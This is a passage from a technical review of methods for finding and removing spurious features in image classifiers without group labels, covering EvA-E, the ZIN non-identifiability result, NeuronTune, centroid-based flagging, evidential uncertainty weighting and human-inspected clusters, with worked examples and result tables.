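In an invented example, a classifier has two cues for a binary label, and the two classes are equally common. The first cue matches the label in 95% of the training images and the second in 90%, and the cues are independent within each class. When they disagree, the first is right more often, so the best classifier for the training data always follows it and is 95% accurate.

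To calculate evidence energy, we give each cue two channels, one for each class. A channel's activation is 1 when the cue indicates its class and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression assigns log odds of log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 to the first cue and log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to the second. If the last layer divides these evenly between the two logits, the matching channels have evidence energies of −1.35 and −0.95 in each class. EvA-E would therefore erase the first cue before the second.

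Suppose the method removes the first cue for both classes, so the refitted layer has to use the second. The table shows the accuracy when both cues behave as they did in training and when one of them becomes random.

| Behaviour at test time | First cue kept | First cue erased |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues as in training | 95% | 90% |
| First cue random | 50% | 90% |
| Second cue random | 95% | 50% |

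Erasing the first cue gains 40 points of accuracy if that cue becomes random and loses 45 if the second cue does. The training images, the network and the evidence energies are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on these can choose correctly in both. If exactly one cue will become random, erasing the first improves expected accuracy only when the first has more than a 45/85 (about 53%) chance of being that cue. The noise condition in He and colleagues' theorem amounts to assuming that the stronger cue is the spurious one.

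### The impossibility theorem

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem also arises in a more general setting. The data are pooled from several environments, such as different places or periods, with no record of which environment each example came from. The paper uses "invariant" for the features that directly cause the label, which correspond to core features.

Their example has two cues, one that matches the label 75% of the time and one that matches it 85% of the time. Half of the data comes from each environment, and either of the following processes could have produced it.

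| Process | First cue, environments 1 and 2 | Second cue, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First cue is core | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| Second cue is core | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

Once the environments are pooled, the two processes are indistinguishable. Both cues are right in 63.75% of the examples under either process, and the other combinations of right and wrong cues also occur at the same rates under both. With environment labels, one could look for the cue whose accuracy stays constant across environments.

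The theorem extends this to any pooled distribution P(X, Y) that includes spurious features. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones. Then there is another way to divide the features, into X′_v and X′_s, such that:

- X′_v differs from X_v and contains at least one feature from X_s.
- X′_v and X′_s, together with some noise variables, generate the same distribution P(X, Y).

The theorem assumes that a causal process with random noise generated the data and that the learner sees only inputs and labels. With a single invariant feature, the proof exchanges the roles of the two kinds of feature:

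1. Draw X_s from its distribution and treat it as the cause of the label.
2. Draw Y from P(Y | X_s).
3. Draw X_v from P(X_v | Y, X_s).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the original distribution, P(X_v, X_s, Y). When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them. The proof reconstructs the pooled distribution without specifying environments, but the example shows that suitable environments can exist.

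Collecting more images from the same sources would not help, because the result concerns the distribution itself. Many of the alternative processes are absurd, since a lake does not determine a bird's species, but rejecting them for that reason requires knowledge about birds that the pairs of images and labels do not contain.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two versions of Colored MNIST. The core feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other, with the remaining feature spurious. In both training sets, shape matched the label 75% of the time and colour matched it 85% of the time. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

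| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape core | Test accuracy, colour core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which infers the environments from a biased model and so needs no environment labels. The paper reported that EIIL outperformed methods with environment labels on the usual version, where shape is core, and greatly improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the reversed version, the biased model relied on the core feature and EIIL discarded it, which shows that EIIL's success depends on the biased model having learned the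 spurious feature.

EvA-E would have the same problem. As with the two-digit Colored MNIST, its results could differ between the two versions only if a different erase ratio were chosen for each.

Under the theorem, a method can still work if its assumptions happen to be correct, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions explicitly. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) doubt that rules such as "the spurious feature is the simple one" will be reliable in practice, because spurious correlations in real data are complex and hard to identify.

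### What restores identification

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an extra variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ uses Z to sort the examples into environments. Training searches for the sorting that makes the relationship between the chosen features and the label vary most between environments, and penalises features in proportion to that variation.

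Whether this works depends on two conditions. Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known:

1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every function ρ.
2. For each spurious feature S, there is some ρ for which H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant.

The first condition means that Z adds no information about the label once we know the core features. The second means that we can use Z to show that every spurious feature is unstable. In the two-cue example, suppose each image came with its season, and the first cue matched the label 98% of the time in summer and 92% in winter, while the second matched it 90% of the time in both. If the summer and winter sets were equally large, the overall figures would still be 95% and 90%, but we could now identify the first cue as spurious because its match rate changes with the season.

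Lin and colleagues also make three assumptions. The model must be flexible enough to fit the data, every feature must carry some information that the others lack, and adding another feature must not cancel a spurious feature's penalty. If all of this holds and the penalty has a suitable weight, ZIN selects exactly the core features. They prove this for separately observed features and for linear mixtures of them, but not for features that a deep network has to learn. Waterbirds breaks the second assumption, since the background adds no information about the label once the bird is known.

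Both conditions are also necessary, though for the second this requires one further assumption. Their necessity rules out computing Z from the training pairs. A function that could depend on the label might put each class in its own environment. The environment would then reveal the label, so even core features would look unstable. Giving every example its own freely chosen weight, as EIIL does, causes the same problem.

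Weak side information may not help at all. In a test on CelebA where the task was to recognise smiles and gender was the spurious attribute, ERM scored 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN scored the same with one other facial attribute as Z, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%. TIVA, a later method described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024), still needs a variable like Z, but uses it as an input alongside the image.

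### Channels that mix features

We can know which feature is spurious and still not know which channels to erase. In the two-cue example, each cue had its own channels. Suppose instead that one channel computes c + s and another computes c − s, where c is the core signal and s is the spurious one. A linear layer can recover the core signal perfectly by weighting the two channels equally, since their sum is 2c. If we erase either channel, the layer can no longer separate c from s, because the remaining channel contains equal amounts of both.

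In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters on Waterbirds. They outlined the bird in every training image and used Integrated Gradients to compare each channel's sensitivity to bird pixels and background pixels. They then kept only the channels that responded most to the bird and fitted a linear classifier to them. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

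| Features for the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 channels | 60.2% |
| 100 channels most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| 300 most bird-focused directions after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| Core part found by a linear autoencoder | 78.7% |
| First 20 principal components of that core part | 81.7% |
| All channels, fitted to images with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

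Selecting channels closed about a third of the gap between ordinary training and balanced data. It did worse after a random rotation, which mixes the channels, so the original channels partly separate bird from background. But the improvement appeared only when Darbinyan et al. kept about 260 channels or fewer, discarding at least 87%. He et al. found that EvA-E's accuracy was falling steeply well before that point, although their network had been trained further on Waterbirds and may have arranged its features differently.

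The autoencoder closed most of the gap by finding new directions in the feature space, but it needed group labels. Selecting channels helped with RegNetY, another network trained with labels, but reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. DINOv2's individual channels seem to mix spurious and core information.

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for better units to erase. They re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features that are more active when the spurious attribute is present and sets them to zero. Someone must still label the attribute in the training images.

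Mixed channels are also hard to recognise by eye. People usually check a channel by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, as Singla and Feizi's workers did. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that, on a synthetic dataset, moderate activations revealed associations that the strongest ones did not. A channel might therefore seem to detect bills, judging by its top images, but also respond to water in others.

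### Evidence from what is missing

Networks can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron can do this if it has a negative connection to a detector for the concept and a positive connection to something else that keeps it active.

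They found that this is common in ImageNet networks. For each channel at the end of a ResNet-50, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one, but only 0.03 with patches chosen for activating the channel least. Many channels that supported one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed, which is useful evidence rather than a bias.

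The same mechanism can hide a spurious correlation. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions using data in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. They tried two corrections during training. The first penalised the network for using a visible patch as evidence for "benign", and the second also penalised it for using the patch as evidence against "malignant".

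| Correction | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Presence only | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Presence and absence | 74% | 88% | 43% |

After the first correction, the network still missed 83% of malignant lesions when a patch was present, because it had learned that malignant lesions don't have patches. The problem seemed nearly solved on images without patches, where the network averaged 77% over the two classes, compared with 81% for a network trained without the bias. Even after the second correction, the network missed more than half of the malignant lesions with patches.

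EvA-E could leave the same kind of bias behind. A channel that responds to the patch is inactive on every malignant training image, so its evidence energy for that class is zero and EvA-E would select it for erasure only for "benign". Its weight against "malignant" would remain, as with the water channel erased for only one class, so a patch could still lower a malignant lesion's "malignant" score.

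A channel that encodes the patch's absence is active on malignant training images and can have low evidence energy for "malignant", so EvA-E could find it. But an ordinary saliency map for one of those images would not explain the channel, because the patch that suppresses it is not in the image. Hesse and colleagues recommend also making maps for images from other classes and looking for inputs that minimise the channel's activation.

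### Correcting only when necessary

Removing a feature everywhere can do more damage than the bias. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises horses by the striped hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Suppressing the hurdles may also suppress stripes in general, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses.

P-ClArC represents an unwanted feature, or artefact, as a direction in activation space. For every image, it resets the activation along this direction to the average for images without the artefact. This would be harmless if all other features lay at right angles to the direction. But in a network trained on images of skin lesions, pale skin and white patches strongly activated the direction for light reflections, even when the image had no reflections.

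Bareeva and colleagues therefore applied the correction only when the network predicted a class associated with the artefact, when a detector found the artefact in the image, or when both were true. The table shows accuracy on lesion images without artefacts.

| Network | Uncorrected | Always corrected | Corrected when both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
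| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

Conditional correction preserved almost all the accuracy on clean images, but it can fail to activate when needed. With reflections added to every test image, VGG16 scored 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with constant correction and 27.4% when correction was applied only if both conditions held.

EvA may do less harm than P-ClArC because it refits the remaining weights, which can make up for some of the lost information. Its separate list for each class also limits each erasure to that class. But it erases the channel for every image, including those where the feature is informative. It can't use a detector to limit erasure to images that contain the artefact, because without annotations nobody has specified what to detect. An alternative is to run the original and the erased layer side by side and send images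 where they disagree to an expert, which Bareeva and colleagues list as a possible trigger for correction.

### When a correlated feature helps

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) argues that a classifier should keep its spurious features and relearn how to use them in each new setting, because these unstable features often contain information that stable ones lack. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, the stable feature was always 75% accurate. The unstable feature was 95% and 70% accurate in the two training environments but only 10% accurate at test time. ERM scored 9.9%, and IRM, which used only the stable feature, scored 74.9%. The paper's method reached 89.2% by learning to reverse the unstable feature.

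It did this without test labels. The stable cue supplies provisional labels Ŷ, which are sometimes wrong. If the two cues are independent given the true label and the stable cue is at all informative, the errors can be corrected exactly:

P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where U is the value of the unstable cue, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels on the two classes. Suppose the provisional labels are 75% accurate on both classes and equal 1 for 30% of the images in which the unstable cue indicates class 1. The true probability of class 1 for those images is then (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.50 = 10%, so the classifier should do the opposite of what the cue suggests.

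This approach depends on knowing which cue is stable, which Eastwood and colleagues learn from labelled training environments. The two-cue example shows why unlabelled test images cannot replace this knowledge. The cues agree on 86% of the training images but only 50% of the test images, whichever cue has become random. Whichever cue we trust, we would conclude from the formula that the other is now useless.

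Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, take a middle position by proposing to reduce a feature's influence by a chosen amount. They call spuriousness "a subjective notion" and note that a sea background can help identify a gull in ordinary photographs. Partial reduction would not help the two-cue classifier, because its predictions would stay the same until the first cue's weight fell below the second's, and then it would follow the second every time. It could help more in a real network, where activations vary in strength, but someone would still have to choose the amount.

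For the two-cue classifier, erasing the first cue improves average accuracy only if that cue is less than 90% reliable where the classifier will be used, assuming the second cue keeps its training accuracy. If the first cue's reliability fell from 95% to 92%, erasing it would still lower average accuracy by two points. Even when erasure lowers the average, it can be worthwhile for improving worst-group accuracy, because on images where the first cue is wrong, the original classifier is always wrong and the erased one is right 90% of the time.

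## Other signals that need no group labels

Evidence energy identifies the channels that contribute most to a prediction, whether they are core or spurious. Several other methods use a second signal that might separate the two, such as which images the network misclassifies or which predictions change after blurring. None of these methods needs group labels, but each relies on an assumption about how spurious features behave, because inputs and class labels alone can't determine which features are spurious.

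### Channels that are active on errors

NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the network's errors. It gives each channel a score for each class:

score = median activation on misclassified images of the class − median activation on correctly classified images of the class

A channel with a positive score is suspect because it tends to be more active when the network gets the class wrong. As in EvA, the feature extractor stays frozen, and the method erases the suspect channels and refits the last layer on the training set. There are three main differences:

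- NeuronTune computes its scores on held-out validation images.
- It erases every channel with a score above zero, so nobody has to choose an erase ratio.
- It erases a channel for all classes if the channel is suspect for any of them.

The method then repeats the scoring and the refit, and uses a summary of the scores to decide which version to keep.

An invented example shows how the scores work. The table gives median activations for four channels in a network that relies heavily on backgrounds.

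| Channel | Waterbirds: correct | Waterbirds: misclassified | Score | Landbirds: correct | Landbirds: misclassified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Trees | 0.3 | 1.9 | +1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Perching feet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Hooked bill | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The water channel looks useful for waterbirds because the network usually classifies them correctly when they are on water. Its positive score comes from the landbirds, which the network tends to misclassify when they are on water. Evidence energy would flag the channel for waterbirds instead. In EvA, when a channel is on only one class's list, the refit can restore its effect through the other class's weight. NeuronTune prevents this by erasing the channel for both classes.

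NeuronTune also erases the bill channel, a weakness of the method, since this channel is core. The network is more likely to mistake landbirds with slightly hooked bills for waterbirds, so the channel is more active on misclassified landbirds. A threshold above 0.3 would keep it, but Zheng and colleagues use zero by default. They argue that in a well-defined task, a channel biased for one class can't be core for another. The bill channel is a counterexample, as is the channel for people, which biases a network's predictions of tench but helps it recognise scuba divers.

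The images that most strongly activated the real channels are consistent with this account. On Waterbirds, the most suspect channels for landbirds responded mainly to water, and those for waterbirds mainly to land. On CelebA, the images that most strongly activated the most suspect channels for blond people tended to have slightly darker hair or backgrounds. Hair colour is the core feature in this task, so some of these channels may have carried genuine evidence, although heat maps showed that they responded mostly to faces.

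### What the theorem assumes

Zheng and colleagues justify the score with a version of the linear data model described earlier. In their version, the spurious part of the input agrees with the label in a proportion p of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The labels are μ and −μ. If gᵢ measures how strongly the spurious direction raises channel i, their Theorem 4.2 states that

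score of channel i ≈ −2μgᵢ

so a positive score identifies channels with a negative gᵢ, which Zheng and colleagues take as the sign of spurious bias. The proof needs four conditions:

1. The spurious part agrees with the label in more than three quarters of the examples.
2. The core noise is much larger than the spurious noise.
3. The network rarely makes an error when the spurious part agrees with the label.
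4. The core part of a channel is about the same, on average, for correct and misclassified examples.

Under the first three conditions, the spurious part agrees with the label in most correctly classified examples and disagrees in most misclassified ones, so comparing the two sets is almost the same as comparing the two groups. The fourth condition fails for the hooked bill, which differs between correctly classified and misclassified landbirds.

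The proof derives the score only for the label μ. For the label −μ, the spurious part changes sign, and the same steps give a score of +2μgᵢ. Any channel with a spurious component therefore has a positive score for one of the two classes, as the water and tree channels do in the example. Since NeuronTune combines the lists, the theorem implies that it erases every such channel, whatever the sign of gᵢ. That would work well if some channels were purely core, but in a network whose channels are mostly mixtures, it would also erase much of the core information.

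According to a second theorem, erasure and refitting bring the model closer to an unbiased one. In the biased model, the spurious direction has total weight z and the core direction has 1 − z, with z close to 1. The proof assumes that every channel responds about equally to the two directions. But then any weighted sum of the channels must also give them equal weight, so z would have to be one half in the original model. This contradicts the premise that z is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't establish that erasure helps. Even if the proof were valid, the refit would only increase the core weight and leave the spurious weight unchanged.

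### NeuronTune's results and controls

The experiments are more convincing than the theory because they include a refit without erasure, a control that the EvA experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA lack. The table shows worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Every refit uses the training set with equal numbers of examples from each class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
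|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Refit without erasure | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Erasure, channels found on training data | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Erasure, channels found on validation data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |

The refit without erasure accounts for about half of NeuronTune's improvement over ERM on Waterbirds, almost all of it on CivilComments, and less than a fifth on CelebA. These proportions are rough because the ERM scores for Waterbirds and CelebA also appear unchanged in other papers and may come from different networks. Comparing the second and last rows avoids this problem and still shows a large benefit from erasure on CelebA.

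NeuronTune does much worse when it identifies channels on training data. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, erasing these channels gives worse results than erasing nothing. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the network has already memorised patterns in the training data. A network that fits nearly all its training data also makes very few errors, so the median for errors is calculated from only a few examples, which may be mislabelled or otherwise unusual.

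Evidence energy has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on errors. With the same type of network, EvA-E came within six points of NeuronTune on Waterbirds and almost matched it on CelebA. It found its channels on training data, but it used group labels to choose the erase ratio.

Zheng and colleagues also tried reducing the suspect channels' activations instead of removing them. They tested this on CelebA and refitted on half of the validation set, which raised NeuronTune's score to 87.3%.

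| Activation kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 87.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

Keeping even 20% of a channel's activation eliminates the benefit, because the refit can multiply the channel's weight by five to compensate. The last layer can therefore still represent exactly the same classifiers unless the weight is fixed at zero. Partial reduction could still work without a refit, since nothing would adjust the weights.

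NeuronTune also helped on ImageNet-A, a dataset that isn't built around a single spurious attribute. It consists of real photographs selected because standard classifiers misclassify them. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-9 scored 24.9% on these photographs before NeuronTune and 37.3% after. The result shows better robustness to difficult images, but not how many of the erased channels were spurious.

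### Examples on the wrong side of their class

Other methods first search for bias-conflicting examples. If the search succeeds, a refit can give these examples more influence, much as it would with group labels.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues compute each class's centroid, the average of its feature vectors, and flag any example that lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. If most waterbirds are shown on water, their centroid will have a strong water component, and a waterbird in a forest may be closer to the landbird centroid.

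Their theorem gives the condition under which this works. Each example has a core value of 1 or −1, equal to its label, and a spurious value of B or −B that agrees with the label with probability ρ. B is therefore the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. The test separates the two groups perfectly if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

For example, suppose ρ is 0.95 and B is 1.5. The waterbird centroid has a spurious value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and a core value of 1, and the landbird centroid has the same values with negative signs. A waterbird on land, at (−1.5, 1), has a squared distance of 8.1 from the waterbird centroid and 4.0 from the landbird centroid, so the test catches it. If B were 1, the squared distances would be 3.61 and 4.01, and the test would miss it.

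| Agreement between spurious feature and label | Minimum strength of the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.41 |
| 55% | 3.16 |

The spurious feature must therefore be stronger than the core feature, and much stronger if the correlation is weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not apply when biases are weaker. EvA makes a similar assumption, that the dominant feature is spurious, but it lacks a check that this method has. If no example in a class lies on the wrong side, the method leaves that class out of its estimate of the spurious feature. In practice, a mislabelled bird or an unusual species could also lie on the wrong side.

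For each class, Li and colleagues then average the flagged and unflagged examples separately and take the midpoint of the two averages. In the example, the averages are (−1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), so the spurious value cancels out and the midpoint is (0, 1). They train a scale and shift for each channel to move every example towards its class's midpoint. Channels that vary with the background should shrink towards a constant, which is a gradual form of erasure. Finally, they refit the classifier on the transformed features, drawing equally from flagged and unflagged examples.

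The full method scored 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. In a separate test of its parts on Waterbirds, the full method scored 91.4%, the transformation alone 87.9% and the balanced refit alone 86.9%. Learning the transformation from random examples instead of the flagged and unflagged groups gave only 74.0%, so the choice of examples matters. Li and colleagues also found that discarding the channels the transformation had shrunk most worked better than discarding random ones.

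### Uncertainty about a prediction

A probability doesn't indicate how much evidence there is behind it. Evidential Alignment tries to measure this as a separate quantity. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain the last layer to produce a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. (This is Wenqian Ye, who was not involved in *Freeze then Train*.) The probability of class k and the uncertainty of the prediction are

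probability = (eₖ + 1) / S

uncertainty = K / S

where S is the total evidence plus K. With two classes, evidence of 0.5 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 60% and an uncertainty of 0.8. Evidence of 29 and 19 also gives 60%, but the uncertainty is only 0.04. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the class probabilities themselves. During training, a penalty discourages the network from claiming more evidence than the data support.

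A second stage refits the last layer on held-out images, with weights that depend on the uncertainty. According to the accompanying text, misclassified images get more weight when their uncertainty is high. But the printed formula gives every correctly classified image a weight of 1 and every misclassified image a weight equal to its uncertainty, which can't exceed 1. Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the network outputs evidence of 18 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird". The uncertainty is 2/20 = 0.1, so this confident error would count for only a tenth as much as a correct prediction.

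The rule as written would give less weight to the examples that reveal the bias. The code may use a different formula, or the improvement may come from another part of the method. Evidential Alignment scored 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 73.6% on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the groups combine diagnosis with race and gender. DFR, which uses group labels, scored 72.7%.

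### Balanced images without labels

The validation set matters a great deal for the Waterbirds results. It contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background therefore does not help predict the class, so the dataset is unbiased even if no one looks at the group labels.

| Method | Images used to find the bias | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
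| NeuronTune | Validation set | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Validation set | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Evidential Alignment | Half of the validation set | 92.2% | 84.4% |

Evidential Alignment refits the last layer on half of this set and draws equally from the two classes. On Waterbirds, that also means drawing almost equally from the four groups, which DFR does using group labels. DFR scores 92.9%, so the balanced data alone could explain the result, without the uncertainty estimates. A refit on the same images with equal weights would show how much the estimates add.

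NeuronTune refits on the biased training set, so it uses the balanced images only to find channels and choose a model. But half of the validation landbirds are on water, so the validation set provides many more informative errors than one with the training proportions would. Balance could be a disadvantage for Li and colleagues' method. If the centroids also came from the validation set, ρ would be 0.5 and the theorem's condition could never hold, so the theorem would not explain why the method works on Waterbirds.

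CelebA is a better test because its validation set is almost as biased as its training set. Men make up 6.0% of the blond people in validation and 5.7% in training. All three methods still score between 83% and 85%, compared with 47% for ERM. This is good evidence that biased held-out images can help, as long as they include some bias-conflicting examples. BAR and the two-digit Colored MNIST have no such examples in training, so a validation set drawn from the same source would have none either.

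### Predictions that change after blurring

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) avoids this dependence on validation data by finding unusual examples in the training set. Earlier methods such as JTT collect a network's errors partway through training, and researchers usually use group labels to choose when to collect them. Kumar's test works after training has finished, when the network classifies nearly every training image correctly.

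One test blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. It assumes that a network uses a shared rule for most images and memorises the exceptions, and that memorised predictions are more fragile. On Waterbirds, the blur averages over a window about a tenth of the image's width.

| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
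| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Only 36.6% of the 462 flagged images are bias-conflicting, but this may be enough. Kumar retrains the whole network, drawing equally from the flagged and unflagged images of each class. We can calculate from the flag rates that about half of the flagged waterbirds are on land. Waterbirds on land therefore make up about 26% of the waterbird images used in retraining, compared with 5% in the original data. The share of landbirds that are on water rises from 5% to about 18%.

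Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups. But the procedure also balances the two classes, which ordinary training did not. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, refitting only the last layer with balanced classes scored about ten points higher than ERM on Waterbirds. Retraining Kumar's network with balanced classes and no flags would show how much the blur test contributes.

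Memorisation is also only one possible explanation for the flags. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a bill, but preserves the broad colours of water or forest. Even if the network had learned a general rule about bills, the predicted class of a waterbird on land could change because the blur removed the bill's shape and left the background. The test would then depend on the core feature being finer than the spurious one.

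In chest X-rays, blur might instead erase a small metal token and leave a large shadow on the lung visible. A classifier that relied on the token would then change its prediction on the typical images. Repeating the test with a perturbation that damages backgrounds more than birds would help separate the two explanations. So far, the evidence comes from one dataset, one training run and one blur size.

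### Concepts instead of channels

Two methods from 2026 look for spurious concepts, which are patterns that can span many channels. This could help when no single channel represents the background, but it adds another step that can fail.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, analyse a frozen network in three steps:

1. They cut patches from held-out images that the network assigns to a class. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the activations of every patch as a sum of ten shared patterns, the concepts, in varying amounts.
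2. For each misclassified image, they change the activations slightly in the direction that most reduces the error, without changing the network's weights.
3. They record which concepts appear or disappear as a result.

A concept's score for waterbirds is the average of two numbers. The first is the increase, after the change, in how often the concept is present in waterbirds the network had missed. The second is the decrease in how often it is present in landbirds the network had called waterbirds. Suppose a sea concept is present in 2 of 10 missed waterbirds before the change and 9 after, and in 8 of 10 misclassified landbirds before and 2 after. Its score is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use.

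With two classes and a linear last layer, the change in step 2 has the same direction for every image of a class, namely the difference between the two classes' weights. A concept therefore tends to appear only if it was absent and the last layer treats it as evidence for the correct class. Evidence energy also uses the information in the weights, so the only new information is the concept's absence from the misclassified images. The bill concept can't appear in an image where the bill is already visible, but it could also get a high score if many of the misclassified waterbirds had hidden bills.

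On Waterbirds, the patches that most strongly activated concepts above the threshold were on average more than 80% background. The presence of these concepts correlated with the actual background at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their factorisation captures complex attributes such as gender poorly. Suppressing the top concepts, without refitting, still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points on CelebA and 17.9 on Waterbirds. The method may have found influential features on CelebA that nobody had annotated.

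The other method returns to confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, train an image-generating model to reconstruct each photograph from a small set of concepts. They then train a linear classifier on the concepts and keep the images that it classifies most confidently. For each class, a concept's score is

|average concept vector in these images · difference between the two classes' weights|

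The method selects concepts that score highly for both classes, uses them to estimate a spurious label for each training image, and then trains with group DRO.

This score is very similar to evidence energy, but it uses the difference between the classes' weights, so it ignores concepts that add equally to both logits. It offers no new way to tell a core concept from a spurious one. Zhao and colleagues' method relies on the same assumption as EvA, that the cues a classifier learns most easily are more likely to be spurious.

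### Letting a person decide

A person who knows the task can supply the information that these scores lack. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* introduces MID, a method in which a person does this at a late stage, when there are only a few groups of images to inspect.

MID starts with images on which the network is unsure, because its most confident predictions are usually for images where all the cues agree, which can hide a bias. In a test with simple shapes, about 60% of the training images followed a pattern in which squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest logits for "square" were all large squares, with no obvious preference for the left. Six images with logits near zero included three non-squares on the left and some squares elsewhere, which revealed the network's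 use of position.

For real photographs, the method has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM and select the training images whose logit for a class is close to zero.
2. Ask BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check their labels, and remove the images with disputed labels.
3. Group the remaining images by their feature vectors, increasing the number of clusters until a person can see a pattern.
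4. Refit the last layer on a balanced set drawn from these clusters.

On CelebA, three clusters were enough. One contained people with hair between brown and blond, another contained unusual images, such as badly lit ones, and the third contained blond people with features associated with men, such as short hair. The network had low confidence on all three, but only the third revealed a spurious correlation. Confidence alone could not distinguish it from the others, because that requires knowing that the task is to recognise hair colour.

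MID raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA. GEORGE, a method that clusters all the training images without selecting the uncertain ones, scored 76.2% and 53.7%. A version of DFR that used group labels for the training set scored 90.2% and 80.7%, so on CelebA the inspected clusters gave higher worst-group accuracy than complete labels.

The method depends on bias-conflicting images having logits near zero. This is plausible for training images, which the network may have learned to classify correctly by a small margin. It is less likely for new images, since Jones and colleagues found many confident errors in the worst groups. A person must also recognise the pattern in a cluster. Short hair on blond men is easy to see, but a hospital's scanner settings might leave no visible trace. Someone could then mistake a spurious cluster for a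 set of difficult images.

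## Choosing how much to erase without group labels

EvA-E refits the last layer without group labels, but someone still has to choose the erase ratio. Each candidate ratio produces a different classifier, and choosing among them can bring back information that the refit did not use. He and colleagues keep the candidate that scores best on what they call unbiased data, which differs from one dataset to the next:

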